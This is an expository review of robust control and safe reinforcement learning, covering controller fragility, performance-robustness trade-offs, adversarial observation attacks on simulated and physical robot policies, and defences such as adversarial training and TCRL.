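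### Errors in the controller's own coefficients

The controller's coefficients can also contain errors. In *Robust, Fragile, or Optimal?* (1997), L. H. Keel and S. P. Bhattacharyya argued that standard optimal and robust design methods can produce controllers that become unstable after tiny changes to their coefficients. In their examples, these fragile controllers usually had very poor gain and phase margins. P. M. Mäkilä criticized the paper in a comment in the same journal in 1998.

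Doyle's system shows the effect clearly. Venkataraman and Seiler write its optimal controller with the coefficients −0.1095, −0.0491, −21.02 and 23.21. The steady command for a constant reading of 1 is then

$$\frac{23.21-21.02\times1.0491}{1+0.1095+0.0491}\approx\frac{23.21-22.05}{1.159}\approx0.9994.$$

The loop is unstable if this number exceeds 1. As in PILOT4, two large terms nearly cancel, which magnifies a small error in either. The coefficient 23.21 can rise by only about 0.003 percent before the loop becomes unstable, so even 23.22 is too high.

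However, this sensitivity depends on how the engineer represents the controller. The same controller can store its model of the system, the two feedback gains and the two filter gains separately. All four gains can then be off by 1 percent in any combination without destabilising the loop, as long as the filter's model receives the command that the controller actually sends. An error in a feedback gain then changes the command and the filter's prediction together, so the two stay consistent. This version tolerates errors roughly 300 times larger than the original version does, although the two behave identically when their numbers are exact.

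Choosing a better form helps only with errors in the coefficients. The filter's value for the actuator gain must still match the real actuator, and the loop becomes unstable in either form if the real gain is 0.07 percent higher. A computer can easily store a coefficient to seven digits, but few motors deliver torque that accurately, so gain error is the more serious problem for a controller on ordinary digital hardware.

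### How much nominal performance a robust controller gives up

Loss of robustness would matter less if a small increase in nominal cost could always restore it. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) bounds this increase for controllers that measure the whole state. It uses adversarial training, a machine-learning method in which a system learns from the most harmful inputs. At each step, an opponent adds a disturbance to the state, on top of random noise. The opponent tries to raise the controller's cost but receives a penalty of p for each unit of squared disturbance. A low penalty allows large disturbances, so the best controller against this opponent is more robust.

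Let σ² be the variance of the random noise. If p is large enough, the extra cost of the robust controller under nominal conditions satisfies

$$c_1\,\frac{\sigma^2\eta^2}{p^2}\;\le\;\text{extra nominal cost}\;\le\;c_2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{p^2\,\nu}.$$

The factors c₁ and c₂ collect other properties of the system and the cost. Controllability is measured by ν, which is how strongly commands can move the state in the direction where they have least effect. If commands can hardly move some part of the state, ν is small and the upper bound is high. η measures how strongly disturbances can move the state under the nominally optimal controller. If η is large, the lower bound implies that robustness must raise the nominal cost. Doubling p weakens the opponent and divides the main term of both bounds by four.

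In one example, the command changes a velocity, and the velocity changes a position at a rate set by ρ. The controllability measure ν over two steps is 0.38 at ρ = 1 but only 0.044 at ρ = 0.3, because the command then has little effect on the position. In simulations, the gap between the nominal and the robust controller narrowed steadily as ρ rose from 0.3 to 1.2.

The loss in performance can be small in a more realistic system. On a linear model of a Boeing 747's flight, the robust controller performed about as well as the nominal optimum under purely random noise. When the average disturbance drifted over time, it performed better than the nominal optimum and two other robust designs. The controllers in this test measured the whole state.

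The opponent's additive disturbances can also represent errors in the model. The opponent sees the state, and without the random noise its best disturbance is a fixed matrix times the state and command. Adding this disturbance has the same effect as changing A and B. Lee and colleagues use that equivalence to prove their upper bound.

When the controller has only partial measurements, the filter that estimates the state must also be robust. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) derives similar bounds for state estimation, with observability in place of controllability. Observability measures how well the sensors reveal each part of the state. When it is poor, the upper bound on the increase in estimation error is high. In a test with a single state variable, the true increase stayed close to the lower bound, while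 the upper bound was too high by several orders of magnitude. The upper bounds are therefore better for identifying which systems face a steep trade-off than for estimating its size.

Doyle's problem combines control and estimation, and Lee and colleagues have only simulation results for that case. Poor controllability and poor observability together made the trade-off worse. They also simulated a cart that balances a pole while a camera tracks a single point on it. When the pole tilts by 10 degrees, a point 95 centimetres up shifts sideways by 16 centimetres, but a point 10 centimetres up shifts by less than 2. With a lower point, it is harder to distinguish a tilt from a movement of the cart, and robustness required giving up more nominal performance.

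Another simulation applied linear controllers, designed from a simplified linear model, to the full nonlinear equations of the cart and pole. The only outside disturbance was slight random noise in the motor. The robust controller had a clearly lower average cost than the LQG optimum with the watched point at 85, 90 and 95 percent of the pole's length, and its advantage grew as the point moved down. The error in the linear model was enough to make the LQG optimum the worse choice.

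In *How are learned perception-based controllers impacted by the limits of robust control?*, Xu, Lee, Matni and Jayaraman (2021) used the same balancing task to compare reinforcement learning with robust controllers built on a learned model, both working from camera images. They varied the height of the visible point on the pole. The settings that are theoretically harder for every controller also affected how much data the learned controllers needed and how well they performed. More training can't remove such a limit, but raising the visible point can relax it.

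## What attacks on trained safe policies show

For most driving and walking tasks, nobody can calculate the optimal policy the way control engineers can for a linear system, so researchers train a neural network and test how it behaves. Liu and colleagues tested their fragility argument by training policies on correct observations and then giving them wrong ones. Their results, which appeared at a conference in 2023, come from small networks that control simple simulated robots. They show how the methods of that time failed, but they don't establish how often current controllers would fail.

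### Six tasks under attack

A car, a drone and a four-legged "ant" each learned two tasks. The run task uses the straight road described earlier, with its speed limit and two boundary lines. In the circle task, a robot earns reward for moving clockwise along a circle, and each step outside a safe strip adds one unit of safety cost. The strip is narrower than the circle, so a robot that follows the whole circle leaves the strip on both sides.

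The cost limit was 5 in every task. The perturbation radius ε was 0.05 for the cars and 0.025 for the other robots. For each task, Liu and colleagues trained five policies from different random seeds and tested each on 50 runs. They applied the maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks described earlier and, for comparison, random errors drawn uniformly from within the radius. The table gives the average undiscounted total cost per run.

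| Task | Steps per run | No error | Random error | Maximum-cost attack | Maximum-reward attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 200 | 0.16 | 16.66 | 184.04 | 184.08 |
| Drone-Run | 100 | 0.00 | 20.53 | 79.00 | 78.82 |
| Ant-Run | 200 | 1.30 | 2.24 | 65.56 | 120.68 |
| Car-Circle | 300 | 1.32 | 29.56 | 38.56 | 89.23 |
| Drone-Circle | 300 | 4.55 | 14.26 | 24.14 | 20.01 |
| Ant-Circle | 300 | 4.47 | 4.86 | 67.43 | 80.59 |

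Both attacks raised the average cost above 5 in all six tasks. A cost of 184 in a 200-step run fits a car that accelerates for about 16 steps and then stays above the speed limit until the end.

The costs in the table are lower bounds on what the worst possible observation errors could cause. In Ant-Run, the maximum-reward attack caused almost twice as much cost as the maximum-cost attack, so the latter did not find the true maximum. Both attacks rely on learned estimates of what follows each action, and these estimates assume that the policy receives correct observations from the next step on.

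### Errors that don't aim at the cost

Random error alone made the policies exceed the limit in four of the six tasks. The cars and drones would have been unsafe with an ordinary noisy sensor if its errors were that large. Random error hardly affected the ants, but both attacks made them very unsafe. Tests with random error can therefore reveal that a policy is fragile, but a policy that passes them may still be unsafe under attack.

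Attacks designed for ordinary reinforcement learning can miss the problem too. In four of the tasks, Liu and colleagues also tried a minimum-reward attack, which looks for the readings that lead to the least reward. It lowered the reward by 12 to 57 percent, but the cost stayed at or near zero in the three run tasks and at 1.17 in Ant-Circle. A car that drives badly may just be driving slowly, which keeps it under the speed limit. Anyone who tested with only this attack would have concluded that all four policies were safe.

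Another attack, from Zhang and colleagues' work on ordinary reinforcement learning, changes the policy's action distribution as much as possible. In Car-Run it produced a cost of 0.04, far less than random error did. Liu and colleagues suggest that such an attack can reduce the reward in a way that keeps the robot away from danger. But in Drone-Circle it produced a cost of 42, more than either of the attacks designed for safety. Whether an error pushes the action in a dangerous direction matters more than how far it pushes, and which attack does this most effectively depends on the task.

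### Other training methods

Liu and colleagues repeated the car experiments with three other methods for training constrained policies. FOCOPS, like PPO-Lagrangian, learns only from runs of the current policy, while SAC-Lagrangian and CVPO also reuse older data. SAC-Lagrangian includes a bonus for unpredictable actions, and the table gives results for the largest and smallest bonuses tested. "Worse attack" means whichever of the maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks caused more cost.

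| Training method | Car-Run reward, no error | Car-Run cost: no error / worse attack | Car-Circle cost: no error / worse attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 561 | 0.2 / 184 | 1.3 / 89 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, largest bonus | 545 | 0.3 / 168 | 1.0 / 113 |
| CVPO | 530 | 0.0 / 23 | 0.0 / 98 |
| FOCOPS | 509 | 0.0 / 27 | 0.0 / 49 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, smallest bonus | 435 | 0.0 / 42 | 5.2 / 84 |

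Every method produced policies that exceed the limit under attack, so the weakness isn't limited to PPO-Lagrangian. But the size of the effect varies. In Car-Run, all five kinds of policy have almost no cost without errors, yet their costs under attack range from 23 to 184. A policy's nominal cost is therefore a poor predictor of how it will behave under attack.

Reward in Car-Run mostly measures distance covered, so a policy with more reward drives faster. The two fastest kinds of car also had the highest costs under attack, as expected if they drove closest to the speed limit. But among the other three, the slowest had the highest cost.

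The bonus for unpredictable actions makes a policy more random, which, all else being equal, lowers its sensitivity L and so tightens Liu and colleagues' bounds on extra cost. Yet in Car-Run the most random policies did far worse than the least random ones, and Liu and colleagues conclude that more randomness doesn't make a policy more robust. However, the most random policies also earned 25 percent more reward, presumably by driving faster, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of L.

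### Does the reward attack hide itself?

An attack that raises the cost may be hard to notice if the robot still does its job well. Liu and colleagues call an attack stealthy if it doesn't lower the reward. They argue that operators usually watch for poor task performance and may not notice a safety violation until there is a crash. On their project page, they write that the maximum-reward attack preserves the reward very well.

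That holds in four of the six tasks. The reward rose from 561 to 625 in Car-Run, from 346 to 359 in Drone-Run, from 703 to 714 in Ant-Run and from 187 to 232 in Ant-Circle. But it fell by a third in Car-Circle, from 447 to 296, and by 83 percent in Drone-Circle, from 707 to 122. Anyone monitoring the drone's progress would notice a drop that large. Later work, such as *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), repeats the claim without these exceptions.

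A true maximum-reward attack could never reduce the reward, because it can leave every reading unchanged. The losses in the circle tasks therefore come from the approximations in the attack. Proposition 1 covers only attacks that raise the reward, so it can't explain those violations. A drone that loses most of its reward isn't following a tempting policy and has probably lost control.

In Car-Run, the maximum-cost attack was just as stealthy, raising reward by the same 11 percent, because speeding increases both reward and cost. In Drone-Run and Ant-Run it lowered the reward, but by less than 2 percent, which an operator could easily miss. A separate check of the car's speed would detect either attack at once if it didn't rely on the same faulty sensor.

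### Attacks by another research group

Much later work starts from this vulnerability and develops defences. *TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), for example, trains policies to withstand errors that build up from step to step. Independent attempts to attack ordinary constrained policies seem to be rare. The most extensive is in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The attack learns from recorded runs of a safe policy and from practice in the same environment, without access to the network it targets.

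The test is only partly independent, because Liu and colleagues had released four of its five main simulated policies. At a radius of 0.2, the average cost over 300 steps rose from 1.1 to 125 in Car-Circle, from 0.1 to 257 in Car-Run and from 0 to 256 in Drone-Run. This radius is four times the one Liu and colleagues used for the cars and eight times the one they used for the drone. At their radius of 0.05 for the cars, the attack raised the cost to 81 in Car-Circle but only to 1.9 in Car-Run, which is within the limit. An attacker without access to the network may therefore need larger errors than one with access.

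Random error was harmful here too. At a radius of 0.1, it raised the average cost to 34 in Car-Run, 39 in Car-Circle and 129 in Drone-Run. The Drone-Run cost is about twice what Fan and colleagues' attack caused at the same radius.

The fifth policy drives a car in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. Under attack, its average cost rose from 0.01 to 12 while its reward fell by only 4 percent, so here the reward did conceal the violations. Fan and colleagues also cite Drone-Run, where the reward rose from 829 to 964 as the radius grew, but even at the largest radius it was 15 percent below the 1,137 the drone earned without an attack.

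Total cost can also make an attack look less harmful than it is. In Drone-Circle, the share of runs that ended early rose from 4 percent at a radius of 0.01 to 94 percent at 0.2, while the cost per step almost tripled. A drone that crashes early has little time to accumulate cost, so the total fell at the larger radii. Early crashes may also explain why Liu and colleagues' attacks on Drone-Circle produced costs of only 20 to 24 while the reward collapsed. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem in its tests by counting a run as a failure if it exceeds the cost budget or misses its goal.

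The attacks also work with recordings from a different policy. Fan and colleagues tried 11 pairs of separately trained policies for the same tasks, and recordings from the other policy typically led to about as much cost as the target's own. If the harmful readings were quirks of a single network, like the narrow spikes in Li and colleagues' explanation, they would probably not carry over so well. This suggests that the weakness lies partly in the task, though separately trained networks can also share the same mistakes.

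### A physical robot

Fan and colleagues also trained a PPO-Lagrangian policy on a small wheeled robot that drives round an indoor track. The policy receives 128 numbers that summarise the camera image, along with the robot's forward speed and turning rate. During training, it was allowed to exceed 0.36 metres per second in 5 percent of its steps. Without an attack, it exceeded that speed in 4.2 percent of steps, which was most of its allowance.

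The robot was supposed to drive 300 steps in each test. At a radius of 0.1, the attack made it leave the track in 17 of 19 tests. It never left the track in 20 tests without an attack or in 5 tests with random errors of the same size. When Fan and colleagues gave the attack access to the network and doubled the radius, the robot left the track in all 9 tests. Random errors of the same size again had no such effect.

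The large number of inputs may explain why random errors did so little. If each of the 130 inputs has the same influence on the steering and the effects add up, random errors mostly cancel, whereas a worst-case error pushes every input in the harmful direction. The worst case would then shift the steering about 20 times as far as a typical random error drawn uniformly from the same range.

These tests are clearer evidence that the robot lost control than that it broke its safety limit. The speed allowance doesn't cover leaving the track, which the reward penalises instead. Fan and colleagues report an average cost of 65 percent under attack, but their measure also counts every step the robot misses after leaving the track. In the median test, the robot drove 93 of its 300 steps, and the other 207 alone give a cost of 69 percent. So the fact that the robot normally used most of its speed allowance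 doesn't explain why it left the track.

Fan and colleagues also altered the 130 numbers directly instead of changing what the camera sees, so their tests represent a fault or an intrusion in the robot's image processing, not bad lighting or a misleading sign.

### Plenty of slack, little distance

Liu and colleagues present their experiments as showing that optimal safe policies are vulnerable. By Lemma 2, an optimal policy uses its whole cost allowance, but the policies they tested didn't. In four of the six tasks, the average cost without errors was 1.3 or less, against a limit of 5. The averages were higher in Drone-Circle (4.55) and Ant-Circle (4.47), but those are undiscounted totals. If the limit applies to the discounted sum and violations are spread evenly over the 300 steps, the policies for these two tasks also used less than half of their allowance.

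A policy that stays well below the cost limit can still be almost optimal in reward. Under attack, the Car-Run policy earned 64 more units of reward than in normal driving and incurred 184 more units of cost. Using this behaviour in 2.6 percent of runs, as in the proof of Lemma 2, would raise the average cost to the limit of 5 but add only 1.7 units of reward, or 0.3 percent. The best use of the remaining allowance might add more, but training could easily miss a gain as small as 0.3 percent.

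The missing slack also can't account for the size of the violations. A policy with zero cost would have had 5 units of slack, but the attacks in Car-Run added 184, so it would also have ended far over the limit. Lemma 2 matters for small errors, which might add only 2 or 3 units, but these experiments hardly test that case.

The policy's cost was well below the allowed threshold, but the car was probably driving close to the speed limit. Under attack, its reward rose by 11 percent, so it probably drove about 11 percent faster. If its violations consisted of speeding, that increase took it from below the limit to above it for most of the run, so it must have been driving within about 10 percent of the limit before the attack.

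Maximising reward leads to this even without Lemma 2. In the earlier example of the faulty speedometer, the best policy stays close to the speed limit even if the cost limit is zero. Optimisation can therefore make a policy fragile even if the policy uses none of its cost allowance.

Fan and colleagues found some evidence that distance matters. They attacked Car-Run policies trained with FOCOPS. These policies drove more slowly than the PPO-Lagrangian policy and earned 7 to 15 percent less reward. At radii up to 0.1 they incurred no cost, even when the attack had access to the network. At 0.2 their cost was between 29 and 68, compared with 257 for the PPO-Lagrangian policy. However, Liu and colleagues' attacks produced a cost of 27 in their own FOCOPS cars at a radius of 0.05. Either the policies differ or Fan and colleagues' attacks missed some harmful readings, so a cost of zero under one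 attack doesn't prove that a policy is safe.

Distance alone may not explain the 11 percent increase in reward. Fan and colleagues give the speed limit in Car-Run as 1.5. If the car's speed readings use the same units, a reading 0.05 too low would by itself let the car drive about 3 percent too fast. The larger increase suggests that the network also overreacts to wrong readings, perhaps to errors in other inputs. This estimate is rough, since the observations may use a different scale and the reward may include more than distance travelled.

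Policies trained with a penalty for changing their action distribution when the reading changes had lower costs under Fan and colleagues' attack, which suggests that sensitivity to the reading makes policies vulnerable. But in Drone-Run, one such policy also earned 553 units of reward with error-free readings, compared with 1,137 for the ordinary policy. It probably flew more slowly, so staying further below the speed limit may have protected it as much as its smoother response did.

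The results in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (2025) are similarly ambiguous. Random noise raised the safety cost of a simulated driving policy from about 2 to over 10. A variant that also received predictions of danger as an input stayed below 3, and its actions varied less. But at a noise level of 0.01, the variance of its actions was only 3.5 percentage points lower, so steadier actions may not fully explain its lower safety cost.

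### How to separate the causes

An experimenter could remove the slack from a trained Car-Run policy without retraining it, by making the car speed from start to finish in 2.6 percent of its runs. Its average cost would then be exactly 5, the limit. Under an attack with a radius of 0.05, the versions with and without slack should both have a cost of about 184. At much smaller radii, where the attack adds only 2 or 3 units of cost, the version without slack should exceed the limit while the original stays within it. Repeating the attack at many radii would show how small an error must be for the slack to keep the policy within the limit.

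To vary the distance, the experimenter could record runs under the maximum-reward attack, which ignores the cost, and score the same runs against higher speed limits, leaving the network and its errors unchanged. The key measurement is how far the limit must rise before the cost falls below 5. If the car exceeds the original limit by no more than the error in its speed reading, even a perfectly smooth controller would have needed that much margin. If the car exceeds it by several times the error, the network or the dynamics must be amplifying the error.

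Testing the effect of smoothness requires new policies, which the experimenter could train under different caps on how fast the average action may change with the reading. The spread of the random actions should stay fixed, because it also affects L. Smoother policies may drive more slowly, so the experimenter would have to adjust the speed limit used in training until all the policies drive at the same speed when the readings have no errors. If the smoother policies still have lower costs under attack, distance can't explain the difference.

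The full experiment would combine these caps with different cost limits, such as 0, 5, 20 and 50. Because PPO-Lagrangian stayed so far below its cost limit, the analysis should use the cost each policy actually reaches, not its limit. Four cost limits, three caps and five random seeds make 60 policies. Liu and colleagues needed about 4 hours on four processors to train a Car-Run policy, so training all 60 would take roughly 240 hours on the same hardware, plus any time the caps add. The experiment should test each policy against several kinds of attack and score it by the most harmful result. It should count runs that end early separately.

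## Training for the worst case and what it costs

Most of the policies in those attacks had trained only on correct readings, so they hadn't learned to handle wrong ones. This suggests a reply to the fragility argument, which is that the designer optimised for the wrong problem. If sensor errors matter, the designer should include them in the task, and the best policy for that task will by definition be safe under them. However, the new task is harder to solve, and its best policy usually collects less reward when the readings are correct.

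### The robust objective

Liu and colleagues state the robust task as

$$\max_{\pi}\;V_r^{\pi\circ\nu}(\mu_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c^{\pi\circ\nu}(\mu_0)\le\kappa\quad\text{for every allowed }\nu.$$

The constraint covers every error rule ν within the perturbation radius, but the formula doesn't specify which rule applies to the reward. An engineer who expects the sensors to usually be right would maximise the reward under nominal conditions. Liu and colleagues collect their training runs under attack, so they instead maximise the reward the policy earns in those conditions.

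Every solution is robustly safe at the chosen radius, but the mixing argument behind Lemma 2 still applies. The worst cost return of a mixture is at most the weighted average of the two policies' worst cost returns. If the robust optimum's worst cost return were below the limit and another policy earned more reward, the designer could use that policy in a small share of runs to raise the reward and stay within the limit.

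This extension, which is not a result from the paper, means that where a more rewarding policy exists, the robust optimum has a worst-case cost return of exactly κ. A car optimised for position errors of up to 10 centimetres may therefore have no safety margin for an error of 11 centimetres.

### When the worst errors depend on the policy

Zhang and colleagues study the same kind of error without a cost limit. Their state-adversarial Markov decision process extends an ordinary decision problem by giving each state a set of readings that the policy might receive instead of the true one. For a fixed policy, finding the most harmful readings is an ordinary decision problem for an adversary whose action is the reading it reports and whose reward is the policy's loss. Choosing the policy as well is harder, because changing the policy can change which readings do the most harm.

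Their three-state example, in which the worst errors cut the optimal policy's reward to zero, also shows this difficulty. At each step, the policy either stays in its current state or moves to the next one in a circle. It earns 1 unit for moving from state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise. An error can replace any state with any other. The table gives the reward return from each starting state with a discount factor of 0.99.

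| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal optimum, correct readings | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Nominal optimum, worst readings | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 34 | 33 | 33 |
| Move with probability 50% | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Move with probability 10% | 61 | 66 | 63 |

The last four policies ignore their readings, so errors can't affect them. Zhang and colleagues give all the values except those in the bottom row, which follow from the same equations.

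A policy that always stays earns the maximum reward from states 2 and 3 but nothing from state 1. To earn anything from state 1, a policy must sometimes move after some reading. Errors can produce the same reading in states 2 and 3, where moving loses reward. So no memoryless policy is best from every state, whereas an ordinary decision problem always has such a policy.

The robust objective averages over the starting distribution μ₀, so it can still have a solution, but the solution depends on μ₀. If every run starts in state 1, moving 10 percent of the time is close to the best any memoryless policy can do. If all three starts are equally likely, always staying is better, averaging 67 against 63.

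Zhang and colleagues suggest that later work could study policies that use their history. In this example, memory would recover almost all the lost reward, provided the controller can observe the reward it has just earned. The controller stays by default, and if staying earns nothing, it moves once and then stays again. This policy earns 99 from state 1 and 100 from the other two states, whatever the readings. As with the car in front of the barrier, much of the loss comes from requiring the policy to act on its current reading alone.

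Ice on the road changes the transition probabilities, so it requires a different model, the robust Markov decision process. In this model, the policy sees the true state, but the transition probabilities can be any in a given set. Zhang and colleagues recommend it for changes in physical parameters such as mass and length. Adding a cost limit that must hold for every member of the set makes it a robust CMDP.

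The two models require different defences. A designer can protect a car against wrong readings by making it respond less to its readings, but on ice the car may need to respond to them quickly to stay on the road.

### Tightening the cost limit

The simplest remedy is to solve the nominal problem with a lower cost limit κ. In the earlier example, the cautious policy has a reward return of 60 and a cost return of 1, and the tempting policy has 100 and 11. Lowering κ from 5 to 3 reduces the best reward return of any mixture of the two from 76 to 68. No mixture meets a limit below 1, because the cautious policy alone has a cost return of 1.

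The slack must cover the cost that errors add, which depends on the final policy. Suppose errors add 1 unit to the cost return of the cautious policy and 6 units to that of the tempting one. The optimum for a limit of 5 uses the tempting policy in 40 percent of runs, so errors add 3 units to its cost return. If the designer subtracts those 3 units from the limit and solves the problem again with a limit of 2, the new policy has a reward return of 64. Its cost return under the errors is only 3.5, so it is more cautious than necessary. With a limit of 3 instead, the errors add 2 units, which brings the cost return to exactly 5, and the reward return is 68.

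Tightening the limit can also reduce reward without any benefit. The two cars on rails earn equal reward, but a robust objective would favour the one that doesn't use its position sensor. A lower limit reduces the reward of both cars and still gives the designer no reason to prefer that one.

A lower cost limit might change the trained policies very little. The undefended Car-Run policy would already have met a limit of 1, and its slack did little to protect it from attacks. A margin in the speed itself, as in the speedometer example, looks more promising. The designer could train the car with a speed limit a few percent below the real one, so that it incurs cost before it is speeding.

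### Penalising sensitivity

Another remedy is to keep the limit and train the policy to respond less to small changes in its readings. Zhang and colleagues justify this by showing that the reward lost to errors in those readings is at most a constant times the largest share of action probability that an allowed error can shift.

*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) reports that this constant is wrong and replaces it with 2R/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest reward of a single step. The correction makes little difference. With γ = 0.99, the constant rises from 19,802R to 20,000R. The bound is very loose with either constant. Two reward returns can never differ by more than 200R at this γ, so the bound is informative only if errors shift less than 1 percent of the probability.

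The penalty used in training is usually a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the policy's probability distribution over actions at the true state differs from its distribution at a nearby reading. For a Gaussian policy with a fixed spread, this is the squared distance between the two average actions, divided by twice the variance. Training can therefore lower the penalty by making the policy respond more smoothly or, if it also adjusts the spread, by making the actions more random.

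Andam and colleagues connect this penalty with two other methods for robust training. Radial trains on a pessimistic version of the policy, which gives good actions the lowest probability that errors could cause and bad actions the highest. WocaR-RL favours actions that would still lead to high reward if errors continued. For each method, they prove that the loss from errors is at most the method's training term plus a multiple of the shift in action probabilities. This helps explain why adding the KL penalty to either method makes policies more robust.

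The penalty's weight also adjusts itself. It rises while the policy misses a target for its worst-case reward and falls once the policy meets it, much as λ does for the cost limit. But the target concerns reward alone, and the minimum-reward attack showed that worst-case reward is a poor guide to worst-case cost. The underlying theorem would also work with the safety cost in place of the reward, giving a bound better suited to constrained tasks.

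When Liu and colleagues tested the KL penalty in their six tasks, the resulting policies kept at least 95 percent of the undefended policies' reward in five. But the worse of the maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks raised their cost to between 14 and 126, and in four tasks the undefended policies did no worse under attack.

The penalty treats braking and acceleration alike, although only acceleration makes the car speed. It also does nothing to keep the car well below the speed limit, and close to the limit even a weak response to a wrong reading is enough to cause a violation. The readings used in the penalty may not be the dangerous ones either, because training selected those that change the action most.

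Liu and colleagues then used the readings from their own two attacks in the penalty. With the maximum-reward readings, the policy failed to learn the task in three of the six cases. The penalty makes the policy respond to these high-reward readings as it does to the original, less rewarding state, so training suppresses the behaviour that earns reward. The maximum-cost readings can have the same effect, because dangerous behaviour often earns reward.

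In Car-Run, however, the penalty with maximum-cost readings worked well. The car kept 98 percent of its reward, and its average cost was about 3 under either attack, within the limit of 5.

### Training under attack

Adversarial training trains the policy on false readings. At every step of a training run, Liu and colleagues compute an attack, let the policy act on the false reading, and record the resulting reward and cost. PPO-Lagrangian then learns from those runs, so λ responds to the cost under attack. The attack also improves during training as its estimates of future reward and cost become more accurate. The perturbation radius starts small and grows to its full size because a strong attack at the start could prevent the policy from exploring.

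A policy that meets the cost limit under the true maximum-cost attack meets it under every allowed error, since no allowed error causes more cost. Training against the true maximum-reward attack guarantees only that no allowed error makes the policy tempting. A policy that earns little reward and often violates the limit is unsafe without being tempting. Neither guarantee holds for the trained policies, because the attacks used in training only approximate the true maxima.

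The table compares both versions with the KL penalty in its original form. Each entry gives the reward under nominal conditions as a share of the undefended policy's, and then the average cost under the worse of the two attacks.

| Task | KL penalty | Trained on maximum-cost attack | Trained on maximum-reward attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 95% / 14 | 90% / 0.0 | 89% / 0.0 |
| Drone-Run | 98% / 52 | 76% / 13.5 | 65% / 6.6 |
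| Ant-Run | 100% / 123 | 88% / 5.3 | 85% / 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 98% / 126 | 60% / 9.0 | 61% / 2.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 85% / 73 | 44% / 11.2 | 51% / 6.8 |
| Ant-Circle | 106% / 82 | 65% / 9.0 | 66% / 5.7 |

Adversarial training prevented most of the violations, but it reduced the nominal reward by about 10 percent in Car-Run, 40 percent in Car-Circle, and half in Drone-Circle.

Policies trained on the maximum-cost attack kept their total undiscounted cost within the limit of 5 under that attack in all six tasks, but exceeded it under the maximum-reward attack in five. If costs are discounted and violations are spread evenly over the run, only the two drones exceed the limit. Training on the maximum-reward attack has a weaker guarantee, but it gave a lower worst cost in every task except Car-Run, where both versions had almost no cost.

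The Car-Run rewards suggest that the car trained on the maximum-cost attack stays safe by starting from a lower speed. It earned 506 with correct readings and 553 under that attack, just below the 561 that the undefended car earns with correct readings. The attack raised the defended car's reward by 9 percent, compared with 11 percent for the undefended car, so it still responds to false readings almost as strongly. The car with the successful KL penalty drove almost as fast as the undefended car, but the attack raised its reward by only 3 percent.

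These figures also show why the choice of reward in the objective matters. Training maximised the reward under attack, and the defended car earned only 1.4 percent less under attack than the undefended car earns without one. The 10 percent loss appears when the readings are correct, because the car has learned to expect readings that make it speed up and so drives too slowly.

Protecting against random errors sacrificed much less reward. Liu and colleagues also trained policies on uniform random errors within the same radius. Tested on such errors, these policies stayed within a cost of 5 in five of the six tasks, compared with two for the undefended policies. They kept at least 96 percent of the nominal reward in every task except Ant-Circle, where they lost a quarter. But the maximum-cost attack still raised their cost in Car-Run to 184, the same as without any defence. Worst-case training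 may therefore be unnecessary when sensors are noisy but not under attack.

On a real car, adversarial training would mean deliberately driving with false readings. Liu and colleagues warn that this could be expensive and that training might become unstable in complex tasks. Their follow-up method, SAFER, introduced in *Towards Robust and Safe Reinforcement Learning with Benign Off-policy Data* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023), uses recorded runs with correct readings instead. It first computes the best action probabilities by solving a convex optimisation problem, without requiring a neural network to represent them. It then trains a network to reproduce those probabilities in a way that also makes the network robust.

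SAFER reached the same reward as methods that learn only from runs of the current policy, with far fewer safety violations during training. This result doesn't measure how safe the finished policy is under attack.

### Errors that drift

A sensor that slowly goes out of calibration produces similar errors from one step to the next. TCRL, by Xu and colleagues, is a defence against errors of this kind. Their attack limits how much the error can change between steps, allowing more change as the errors grow.

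For a memoryless policy, correlation over time should not make the true worst case any worse. The most harmful adversary in Zhang and colleagues' construction needs to know only the current state, and an adversary that can choose any reading within the radius can also choose readings that drift. Xu and colleagues write that all their attacks stay within the same radius, so if their attack does more damage than the maximum-cost attack, that attack has missed some harmful readings.

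TCRL estimates the worst-case cost without simulating an attacker, by computing bounds on the actions that the network could take at any reading within the radius. A second network estimates the cost return if the most harmful of these actions is taken at every step, and training keeps that estimate under the limit. Two further constraints limit the reward sequence's correlation over time and how abruptly its distribution changes, which should make the rewards harder for an attacker to predict.

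Xu and colleagues compared TCRL with training on the maximum-cost attack in four tasks, two of which use a rolling ball. Each cell of the table gives the figure for maximum-cost training first, then the one for TCRL.

| Task | Nominal reward kept | Cost under maximum-cost attack | Cost under correlated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 69% / 83% | 8.6 / 15.6 | 25.3 / 3.8 |
| Ball-Run | 89% / 91% | 4.6 / 6.6 | 29.3 / 1.6 |
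| Car-Circle | 88% / 92% | 2.7 / 7.6 | 2.8 / 2.4 |
| Car-Run | 94% / 93% | 0.4 / 0.7 | 0.4 / 0.2 |

Each method does better against the attack it was designed for. Under the more harmful attack in each task, TCRL is safer with the ball and maximum-cost training is safer with the car. In the ball tasks, the correlated attack found harmful readings that the maximum-cost attack missed.

The paper's headline figure, a reduction in cost of up to 190.77 times, comes from a comparison in Car-Run, where the cost was 34.52 with training on random noise and 0.18 with TCRL. Maximum-cost training had already reduced the cost to 0.36.

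The Car-Run test is also weak evidence of safety, because the correlated attack did worse by its own objective than no attack at all. It is meant to lower the reward and raise the cost, but the TCRL car earned 900 under attack and 760 without it, and its cost rose by only 0.18.

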